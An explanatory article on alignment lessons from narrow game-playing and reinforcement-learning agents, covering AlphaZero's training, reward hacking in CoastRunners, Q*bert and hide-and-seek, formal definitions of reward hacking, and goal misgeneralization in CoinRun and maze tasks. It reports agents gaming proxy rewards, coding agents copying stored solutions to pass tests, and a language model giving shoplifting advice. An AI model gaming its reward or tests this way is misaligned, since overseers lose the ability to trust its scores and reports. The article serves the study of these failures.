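# What Narrow Superhuman AI Systems Show About Alignment

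## Game-playing systems and the alignment questions put to them

A narrow AI system perceives and acts in only one domain, such as a board game. In chess and Go, narrow systems play far better than any professional. AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their builders intend. It mostly concerns general agents, which pursue tasks across many domains and have broad knowledge of the world, including knowledge of people and of how developers train AI. A chess program lacks this knowledge, but it beats people at a difficult task, and researchers can inspect, attack and retrain it with little risk. Alignment researchers have therefore used game-playing systems as evidence about how goals go wrong and where systems have hidden weaknesses.

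### How an AlphaZero-style player works

For decades, people wrote chess knowledge into chess programs by hand. Deep Blue, which defeated the world champion in 1997, and the programs after it scored positions using features that grandmasters had devised, such as king safety, and searched enormous numbers of continuations. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that uses no handmade features. It starts with only the rules of the game and a neural network with random parameters, and learns the rest by playing against itself.

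The network takes in a board position and produces two outputs. The policy network assigns a probability to every move, a first guess at what is worth playing. The value network produces a single number between −1 and +1, an estimate of how the game will end. (In AlphaZero these are two parts of one network, which is why some papers speak of a policy head and a value head.)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that White is choosing among three moves: taking a pawn, castling, or giving check. The policy network assigns them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. On that guess alone White would take the pawn. AlphaZero first runs a tree search, which examines possible continuations one at a time. Each continuation that begins with a given move counts as one visit to that move. To decide where the next visit goes, the search computes a score for every move, in the usual formula

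$$Q + k\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

where $Q$ is the average value of the positions reached through the move so far, $P$ is its probability from the policy network, $n$ is its number of visits, $N$ is the number of visits to all moves together, and $k$ is a constant. A move gets a high score if it has led to good positions, or if the policy network favours it and the search has hardly touched it.

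Suppose that after 16 visits the pawn capture has had 12, castling 3 and the check 1. The capture loses a bishop a few moves later, so its average has fallen to −0.1, while castling averages +0.2 and the check −0.2. With $k = 1$ the scores are about 0.08, 0.50 and 0, so the next visit goes to castling. If the averages don't change, 100 visits will be split roughly 17, 81 and 2. In a match the program then plays the most visited move, which is castling.

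Training uses the same counts. In self-play the program chooses the moves for both sides by this kind of search, and at the end the rules supply a result $z$: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. For each position along the way, the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ a little so as to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

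The first term is the squared error of the value estimate $v$. If White wins the example game and the value network's output was 0.1, that term is 0.81. The second term compares the policy network's guess $\mathbf{p}$ with the shares of visits $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, here 0.17, 0.81 and 0.02. It is 1.11 for the original guess and would fall to 0.55 if the guess matched the search exactly. The third term only keeps the parameters small. After enough such adjustments, with no person grading moves at any point in the loop, the network favours castling in positions like this one before any search, so later searches start from better and better guesses.

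Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero for 700,000 steps, with 5,000 specialised chips generating games and 64 newer ones updating the network. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match at one minute a move, the fully trained version won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

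The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first to show that a program can be "general *and* strong". The algorithm is general, but Silver and colleagues used it to train separate networks for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Each finished player is therefore a narrow system, and the one that plays chess cannot play Go.

Much of the later research uses two open-source descendants, Leela Chess Zero and KataGo. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes Leela Chess Zero as training its policy network on visit counts and its value network on game results, as above. KataGo does the same for Go and adds extra training targets, such as which player will own each point of the board at the end of the game. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that these extra targets speed up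 learning and are not used to choose moves.

### How strong the programs are

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which convert results into a number. A player rated $R_A$ should score, on average,

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

points per game against a player rated $R_B$, where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 means 91%.

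ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) gives the top human player, Magnus Carlsen, 2804 points in December 2026. *CEGT* (Schüle, 2026), a rating list maintained by computer-chess enthusiasts, puts Stockfish 18 at 3612 on a single processor. Under the Elo formula, that gap means Carlsen would score about one point in a hundred games. The calculation is not strictly valid, because Carlsen earned his rating against people and Stockfish against other programs, and Elo ratings are comparable only within the same pool of players. Stockfish is clearly stronger, but the size of the gap is uncertain. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) shows how much ratings can differ between pools. It rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, both for variants of chess with shuffled starting positions.

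The programs are still improving. Stockfish's developers estimate that version 19, released in 2026, is up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18. A 44-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 56%. Stockfish grew out of older search methods than AlphaZero's, but its developers used a network from Leela, a program in the AlphaZero line, to rescore the hundreds of billions of positions on which they train Stockfish's own, much smaller network.

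For Go, the strongest evidence comes from matches against professionals. DeepMind's AlphaGo, AlphaZero's forerunner, beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017, both without a handicap. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world number one, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, meaning that Black has two stones on the board before White's first move. Shin lost the first game and won the other two. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) calls KataGo the most capable Go program and Shin the first player to beat it in an official game. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026) reports that Shin opened the deciding game with an 18.5-point lead and an estimated 99% chance of winning, and had five hours to think, while KataGo had to answer within 20 seconds. Other professionals had lost heavily to KataGo with the same handicap. The gap between the best living player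 and KataGo, when it moves fast, is therefore probably around two stones, and it is larger for most professionals.

A third measure is strength at a given number of visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that the KataGo network they studied plays at about the level of a top-100 European player without any search. With 4,096 visits a move it is already much stronger than the best humans, and with ten million it is far beyond them. The pattern holds in chess, where Sandmann and colleagues had Leela's policy network play on the website Lichess without search. It reached ratings between about 2,100 and 2,300, which is the level of strong amateurs. "Superhuman" therefore describes a network together with an amount of search, which is why the researchers who later beat KataGo with simple strategies reported how many visits it had been using.

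### Opponents and overseers

An overseer is a person or process that trains, tests or corrects a system. AlphaZero's overseers change its network's parameters from outside, but the network cannot model them because it receives no information about them. Its input is a set of grids recording where the pieces stand, plus the few other facts that the rules require. Nothing in this input identifies the developers or distinguishes a test from a training game. The network outputs move probabilities and a value for the position, and the only action these can lead to is moving a piece.

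If test games look different from training games, a network could come to play differently in them, which would make the tests a poor guide. But the network would be reacting to an arrangement of pieces. To infer that people are checking its play and will alter it if they dislike what they see, it would need facts about people and training that a chessboard does not contain.

AlphaZero-style players model their opponents constantly, because half the moves in a search tree belong to the other side and the search has to assume something about how that side plays. Wang and colleagues explain that in self-play the player samples the opponent's moves from its own policy network, which makes sense because the opponent is a copy. The program they trained to attack KataGo could not rely on that, so it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This gave it a good model of its opponent but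 no model of an overseer, who would respond by retraining the system, correcting it or switching it off, none of which is a move in Go.

AlphaZero lacks the ability to represent its overseers and training and to choose actions based on how they will respond. This ability can be called strategic generality. General agents built on language models at least have information they could use for this, because their training text includes descriptions of AI companies, safety tests and training methods. A system without strategic generality can accidentally mislead the people who judge it, but it cannot set out to deceive them.

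### Ways for a goal to go wrong

A designer who finds the win-or-loss signal too slow might instead reward a chess program for every piece it captures. Capturing pieces would then be a proxy goal, which is something a system is rewarded for, or has learned to pursue, that usually goes with what its designers want but is not the same thing. The program might pass up a checkmate so that it could keep capturing pawns. That would be specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated reward in a way that defeats its purpose.

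Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward is correct. Suppose a delivery robot is rewarded only when a parcel reaches the right person, and in every training run that person is waiting at the front door. The robot may learn to go to front doors. If it does, then at a house where the recipient is sitting in the garden, it will steer round the flowerbeds, climb the steps and leave the parcel with nobody. This differs from a failure of ability, such as falling over on the steps, because the robot competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation.

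The reward for captures is a failure of outer alignment, meaning that the training signal doesn't express what people want. The delivery robot's behavior is a failure of inner alignment, meaning that the trained system doesn't pursue what the signal expresses.

The question of outer alignment hardly comes up in chess and Go, because the designers want a program that wins and the rules determine who won. Few tasks outside games are like this. No rule determines whether medical advice was good, so developers who train a system to give it depend on human judges, who make mistakes and can be flattered. Superhuman game players are therefore weak evidence about outer alignment. They are better evidence about inner alignment, because any flaw they still have persisted despite a nearly faultless training signal.

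### Learning from systems that could not evade oversight

People usually make a technology safe by studying its failures. They might not get that chance with a sufficiently capable general agent that had the wrong goal and could resist correction. Its overseers would have to handle the first dangerous system correctly on the first attempt, using what they had learned from earlier, weaker ones. Narrow systems are an obvious source of such lessons, because people have had years to examine them and a mistake led to nothing worse than a lost game. But these systems were safe to study largely because they had no representation of oversight and so no means of evading it, which might not be true of a dangerous general system. Researchers disagree about how much people can learn from narrow systems about handling one that could evade oversight.

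Some of the relevant cases involve no superhuman play. They include Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares; CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin; and simulated robots that learn to move about or grasp things. These domain-limited systems are relevant whether or not they beat people, because a Sokoban network, like AlphaZero, has no representation of its overseers. They are also easier to learn from in some respects. An observer can usually tell what the right action was, which is often impossible when a superhuman Go program plays a strange move, and researchers can retrain a small network many times while changing one thing about its training. But these systems offer no practice in judging decisions that are better than the judge's own, so evidence about that has to come from chess and Go.

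## Agents that maximised the score instead of playing as intended

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning, which was exactly what its designers wanted. In most other tasks, designers have to reward a proxy for what they want.

### The boat that never finished

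CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game that the AI company OpenAI included in a set of racing games for testing reinforcement-learning algorithms. Most people would take the aim to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats. But players score points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing round the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would reflect good racing.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent playing a boat-racing game. The agent found an isolated lagoon, where it circled and repeatedly knocked over the same three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but the agent still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

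A boat can score more by circling than by finishing the course, as a made-up example shows. Suppose each target is worth 100 points, and a boat that completes the course hits 50 targets in two minutes. It scores 5,000 points, and then its race is over. A circle in the lagoon takes six seconds and earns 300 points, so a circling boat makes 20 circles in two minutes and scores 6,000. If the targets didn't reappear, the circling boat would earn 300 points and then nothing.

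A 2,000-point bonus for finishing works in a two-minute game, because racing now earns 7,000 points, but not in a ten-minute game. There the agent can circle for eight minutes, collect 24,000 points, and then race to the finish for another 7,000. To remove the incentive altogether, the designers would have to stop the targets from reappearing or deduct more points for each second in the lagoon than the boat can earn there.

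As more general remedies, OpenAI suggested training agents to imitate human players, having people rate the agent's play, or inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games. It noted that the last could fail, since an agent might learn from racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road that doing so was unimportant, even where it was dangerous.

### A million points in Q*bert

In the arcade game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of blocks and completes a level by changing the colour of every block. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks to play it with a simple evolutionary method. In each round, they made 798 randomly altered copies of a network and had each copy play. They then picked the top 50 copies by score alone and moved the network towards a weighted average of them.

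One evolved player collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was beside it and jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed and died. The player lost a life but got enough points for killing the enemy to earn another, so it could repeat the trick over and over. Like the boat's circling, this did not depend on a bug in the game's code.

Another player did find a fault. It completed the first level and then jumped around, apparently at random. The game failed to advance to the next level, the blocks began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million before time ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why. The same network got a low score in 22 of 30 test games, but it still averaged 263,242 points, compared with 12,775 for the best player from a competing evolutionary method. Someone who saw only these averages would have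 concluded that it was an exceptionally good player, and watching a single game would probably not have revealed the bug.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems. It separates agents that exploit a flawed reward, as the boat did, from agents that break constraints the designers thought the environment imposed. The accounts show that both kinds of failure occur in many areas of machine learning. They can't show how often, because researchers remember and submit the surprising cases.

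### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams of simulated agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek. Hiders received +1 at each moment when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them; seekers received the opposite. The arena contained boxes and ramps that agents could move and lock in place, but no reward for using them. For the first 40% of each game the seekers could not move, and neither team earned anything. Six strategies appeared in order:

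1. Seekers chased, and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders pushed boxes together or against walls, locked them, and hid inside.
3. After another 75 million, seekers dragged ramps to these shelters and jumped in.
4. Ten million games later, hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there before building.
5. After 380 million games in total, seekers took a box to a locked ramp, climbed from the ramp onto the box, and rode the box to the shelter.
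6. Hiders locked all the boxes before building.

The researchers had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. The box riding, which they called surfing, was possible because they had programmed each agent to move by applying a force to itself, whether or not it was touching the ground. An agent standing on a box could therefore grip it and push itself and the box along together. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that there were strategies "we did not know our environment supported".

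Whether surfing was a failure depends on what the designers wanted. The seekers did find the hiders, and the project aimed to see whether competition would produce inventive behaviour. The researchers discouraged another exploit, in which hiders escaped by leaving the arena behind a box, with a 10-point penalty for agents that went too far outside it. According to a Packt Hub summary, hiders also used flaws in the contact physics to get rid of ramps, and seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

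In a variant of hide-and-seek, hiders had to protect food from the seekers. Baker and colleagues hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, while the seekers were still frozen, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. The researchers tried penalising hiders for going near the arena's walls. When the penalty applied throughout the game, the hiders stayed near the middle and used a long box to push the seekers into the corner from a distance, though they took about twice as long to learn this.

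### Gran Turismo Sophy

Designers who expect such problems can do much better, as a team at Sony AI did with Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent for a realistic car-racing game. The team built the agent's reward as a weighted sum of up to eight terms and tuned the weights by hand (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022, *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*).

The main reward term gave the agent credit for each metre of progress along the track's centre line. A driver can gain metres by cutting corners, so the agent received no progress reward while off the track, as well as a penalty that grew with its speed and the time it spent there. It also received penalties for hitting walls and, on two of the three tracks, for letting the tyres slip.

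With the progress reward alone, an agent behind a fast opponent learned to follow it, since this earned plenty of reward without the risk of a crash. Wurman and colleagues therefore added a bonus for gaining ground on nearby cars. If $d$ is the agent's lead over an opponent in metres, negative when it is behind, and $d'$ is its lead a moment later, the bonus is proportional to

$$d' - d$$

An agent that gains ten metres, drops back ten and gains them again earns the bonus for only ten metres, not twenty, because moving back subtracts as much as moving forward adds. The researchers included this symmetry because it rules out the kind of loop that the boat-racing agent found.

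Sportsmanship was harder because racing rules penalise drivers for some collisions, and human judges, called stewards, decide which ones from the context. The researchers first tried basing penalties on who was to blame, but the more accurately they tried to model blame, the more aggressive the agents seemed to the stewards and test drivers. They switched to penalising every collision regardless of fault, and added an extra penalty for hitting a car from behind. This was not enough on the fastest track, where raising the general penalty made the agent timid. They therefore added a separate penalty for collisions likely to count as unsporting.

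In July 2021 four copies of the agent lost 86–70 to four of the world's best players. The researchers enlarged the network, gave it better training opponents and made small changes to the rewards, and in October the agents won the rematch 104–52. People still had to choose which version would race, so a committee reviewed test results and videos of the candidates, and test drivers raced against the finalists. The agents still received two penalties for excessive contact in the last race. The reward approximated fair driving well only because experts kept judging the results and the researchers kept changing the reward.

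### Defining reward hacking

Researchers usually call specification gaming by a reinforcement-learning agent *reward hacking*. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, used the boat race to illustrate that "you kind of know it when you see it". Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule for choosing actions, and $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that it earns on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. Two reward functions, 1 and 2, are hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

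$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises one reward and lowers the other. For the boat, the proxy reward, which the agent trains on, is the score. The true reward, which expresses what the designers want, is 1 if the boat finishes and 0 otherwise. With the invented numbers, switching from racing to circling raises the proxy reward from 5,000 to 6,000 and lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.

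Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, because no set of clean rooms scores higher than another set that the owner prefers.

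That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans the attic on half of all days and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic on 40% of days and the kitchen every day. The first earns more proxy reward per day (0.5 against 0.4) but less true reward (0.5 against 1.4). Skalse and colleagues proved that if every policy is available, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one of them is the same for every policy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this result and corrects a companion theorem, confirming that some useful unhackable proxy exists for almost any finite set of policies.

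The definition is very strict, because a proxy fails it if any bad switch exists, even one that training would never make. Laidlaw's *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward tend to rise together. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The boat also fails this test if human play is the base policy.

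### When stronger agents did worse

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied when training makes agents switch from intended behaviour to raising their score at the expense of the real goal. They trained agents on nine proxy rewards that were deliberately slightly wrong, and used the true reward only to evaluate the results. In four simulated environments, the agents controlled some of the cars on a highway, set social-distancing rules in an epidemic, gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, or played the Atari game Riverraid.

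The researchers mainly varied capability by changing the size of the agent's network, with the largest networks 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest. As further checks, they varied the length of training in Riverraid, the precision of the agent's actions in traffic, and the accuracy of its information about infections in the epidemic. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward. In five of the nine cases, the larger networks earned less true reward, and in four of those five, true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues call these drops phase transitions.

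In one case, neural networks controlled cars joining a highway from a side road. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded the networks for the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks merged, which slowed the traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped their car on the side road and never merged. In a hypothetical example with 20 cars, all of them would travel at 27 metres per second if one merged. If that car stopped instead and the other 19 travelled at 30, the average would rise to 28.5, but the passengers in the stopped car would never arrive.

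In the epidemic simulation, the proxy covered health and the economy but left out political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see signs of infection such as full intensive-care wards. This kept illness and the average level of restrictions low, but governments might find such early restrictions hard to defend.

The insulin case is more debatable. Larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but they used so much more insulin that treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they define the true reward as the patient's expected cost, but a patient with good insurance might prefer the larger networks' treatment.

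Greater capability did not always hurt. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more. (Some agents did find a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.)

The researchers designed the proxies to be wrong, so five failures out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. The sharp drops matter more, because they mean that good behaviour by a small agent is weak evidence about a larger one trained on the same reward. A simple comparison of the proxy and the true reward would not have given reliable warning either, since agents hacked proxies even when the two were strongly positively correlated.

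### Were these ordinary bugs?

Much of the work on hide-and-seek and Gran Turismo can fairly be described as ordinary debugging, in which the designers noticed strange behaviour and corrected the reward or the simulator. But the problems were easy to notice for several reasons. Anyone watching the burning boat go round in circles could see that it wasn't racing. The agents, like AlphaZero, had no way to behave better in front of an observer. The researchers could also check the reward against other measures, such as whether the boat finished the race. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tells developers to log real measures of the task separately from the training reward.

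Sometimes the true reward can't be measured, or can only be measured too late. Pan and colleagues tested whether software could detect misbehaving traffic and epidemic agents without seeing the true reward. Each detector measured how far a new agent's actions differed from those of a smaller agent that people had checked. Detectors can be scored by the chance that they rate a random bad agent as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, which is 50% for guessing. The best results were close to 90%, but every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

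Even visible misbehaviour can be hard to diagnose. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a set of exercises for teaching reinforcement learning, describes a small simulated world with pits that the agent should avoid. When falling into a pit earns a reward of +20, jumping in is the best policy, and the agent learns it in all ten training runs. With a reward of +5, the agent also heads for the pit, but only because it has not trained enough to find a better policy. The two agents behave alike, and the +5 case was at first mistaken for reward hacking. More training would fix the +5 agent, but the +20 agent needs a different reward. The two cases could be told apart by calculating the best policy exactly, which is feasible only in very small environments.

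The number of environments is a further difficulty. Baker and colleagues warned that researchers would not be able to keep judging agents by watching them as environments grew. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training run whose developers audited their environments beforehand and still had to make 305 fixes during the run, across 114 collections of environment code. Some fixes were for broken tasks, but other environments gave away answers. One public set of programming tasks, for example, left the correct solution in the project's version history. Language models hack rewards in such environments, and *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes agents copying the stored solution. The copied code is correct and passes the tests, so a developer would have to examine how the agent produced it to notice anything wrong.

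Designers are also working on more systematic repairs. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, an agent that fully optimises a repaired reward does at least as well on the true reward as a chosen reference policy. This rules out reward hacking in Laidlaw's sense, though not in the stricter sense of Skalse and colleagues. With human players as the reference policy, a boat would race at least as well as they do, but further gains in its score might not improve its racing.

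## Agents that learned the wrong goal from a correct reward

Unlike the boat-racing agent, whose reward was wrong, the imaginary delivery robot had a correct reward and still left a parcel at a front door with nobody there. Researchers have produced this failure, called goal misgeneralization, in real agents.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game built to test how well agents handle levels they have never seen. A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to a single coin at the far right. A collision kills the character, and only the coin earns a reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few routes.

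Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels with a coin at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores coins still collects some by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way, and it collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that only ran and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent plausibly did slightly better because it was better at staying alive.

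Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of the training levels made the agents far more likely to go for the coin in testing, and doing it in more levels helped further.

On every original training level, the same play would earn the same points whether the reward was 10 points for touching the coin, as it actually was, or 10 points for reaching the right-hand end. A hundred thousand such levels therefore provide no more evidence about which goal is right than a single level does. When the coin is elsewhere in even a few levels, running past it earns nothing there, so training can correct the agent.

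When two goals earn the same reward throughout training, which one the network learns depends on which is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to favour goals that rely on simpler features or give more frequent signs of progress. Running right probably has both advantages, since the coin takes up only a few pixels and the agent reaches it only once.

The boat scored high even though it failed to race, whereas the CoinRun agent scored badly in the test levels on the same reward it had trained on. Measuring that reward would expose the CoinRun agent's failure, but only in levels where the coin had been moved. The boat needed a better reward, while the CoinRun agent needed different training levels.

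Like AlphaZero, the agent had one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues also found that the two parts had learned different proxy goals from the same correct reward, in place of the coin. The estimates were highest near the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them across 950 images. An agent guided by those estimates should stop at the wall. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

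### Cheese, corners and context

In a second experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent drawn as a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a related network of 3.5 million parameters, which had trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right five-by-five squares.

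With the cheese elsewhere, this network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the two routes shared a stretch and then parted. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so someone who always guessed "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model raised the accuracy to 82.4%, using only three distances:

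- from the cheese to the corner, in a straight line;
- from the parting of the routes to the cheese, in a straight line;
- from the parting of the routes to the cheese, in steps through the maze.

The model removed over a third of the errors. Straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. Cheese that was close in a straight line therefore attracted the network more, even if walls made the path long.

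Mini and colleagues next looked inside the network. Halfway through its processing, it represents the maze as 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. In 11 channels, values were high wherever the cheese was. To test whether the network uses these channels to choose its route, they replaced the channels' contents with values recorded in other mazes. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the swap changed the network's preferred move where the routes split in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place, the swap changed the move in only 11%. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly by encoding the cheese's position, though they carry some other information too.

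The researchers also tried a smaller change, setting just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage to a high value, at a chosen spot in one channel. The agent often went to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. Steering the agent was harder when the chosen place was far from its usual path towards the corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

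Mini and colleagues also recorded how the network's internal values changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting that difference made the network much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it a second time did not make it more likely. Adding a similar adjustment for the corner drew the network there, but subtracting it had no effect.

The network had therefore learned to seek both the corner and the cheese, and the layout of the maze influenced which one it pursued. Tests of such a system reveal its goal only in situations like the ones tested. If a tester happened to put the cheese close to the network's usual path, the network would succeed repeatedly, and the tester might conclude that it had the intended goal.

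### Cases outside these games

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea to any learning system, whether or not it represents a goal internally. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system could have done the intended task in the new situation, perhaps after a little tuning.

In one example, an agent in a simulated landscape had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in that order alongside it, and the agent learned to follow the bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent received each penalty as part of its input, so it had the information it needed to stop following the bot.

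In another example, an agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present and shields were valuable. In games of 200 steps, it kept favoring shields over apples after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on games of 100 steps did not have this problem.

A third agent caused the change in its own situation. It earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. While it was unskilled, chopping faster always earned it more reward. Once it became skilled, it usually felled every tree, and it then earned almost nothing for a long period before it learned to leave some standing.

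Shah and colleagues also gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten worked examples of asking a user for two unknown numbers and then doing a sum. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher produced the question "What's 6?"

It is unclear whether the reward was correct in the last example. InstructGPT, a language model trained on human judgements to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Perhaps it had seen few harmful requests in training and had learned to be informative whatever the question. But the judges had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such answers, in which case the reward was at fault. The reward for a given action is easy to check in CoinRun, but it can be hard to establish when it depends on human judges.

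Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to make the agent fail, so the examples can't show how common the problem is. But the problem can also arise in environments that weren't designed to cause it, such as the video game Pong. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, and *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that agents can learn to position their own paddle by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

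### Training against the wrong goal

More varied training is the obvious remedy. Shah and colleagues found that a CoinRun agent trained with coins placed throughout the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. But designers have to know what to vary. Minimax regret training is designed to find the informative levels automatically.

Regret is the difference between what an agent earns and what it could have earned. If $V(\pi,\theta)$ is the average reward of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$, the regret is

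$$G(\pi,\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\theta) - V(\pi,\theta)$$

Suppose there are 1,000 mazes, each with one point for reaching the cheese, and the cheese is in the corner in 995 of them. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.995 points, so ordinary training that gets within 1% of the best possible average may stop there. But in each of the other five mazes, the mouse scores 0 when it could have scored 1, so its regret is 1, the highest possible. If a second program, the adversary, keeps choosing the mazes with the most regret, the mouse will train on those five until it learns to go to the cheese.

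Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved two theorems about this problem, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If training stops once the agent's average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, an agent that pursues the wrong goal can meet that condition when the share of levels that distinguish the wrong goal from the right one is at most $\varepsilon$. If training brings the agent's worst-case regret within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum, the agent will earn within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward on any mixture of the levels.

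They then tested real training methods, which only approximate this ideal, on three small maze tasks. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. The third, Keys and Chests, came from Langosco and colleagues. It rewards the agent for opening chests, but keys are scarce in training, so the agent learns to collect keys and keeps collecting them when it has more than it needs.

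In the corner task and in Keys and Chests, ordinary training taught the wrong goal unless about 10% of the training levels distinguished it from the right one. In the dish task, 1% was enough, so the 2% that sufficed in CoinRun is not a general threshold. Every regret-based method succeeded in the corner task with 1%. The strongest method succeeded in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals, but it relied on an algorithm that calculated the best possible score for each level, which is available for few real tasks.

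The more realistic methods estimated the best possible score on a level from the agent's highest score on it so far. In Keys and Chests, one of these methods did worse than ordinary training. The agent rarely scored well by luck on the levels that distinguished the goals, so the regret estimates for those levels were unreliable. The approach also assumes that such levels can occur in training and that the reward is correct when they do.

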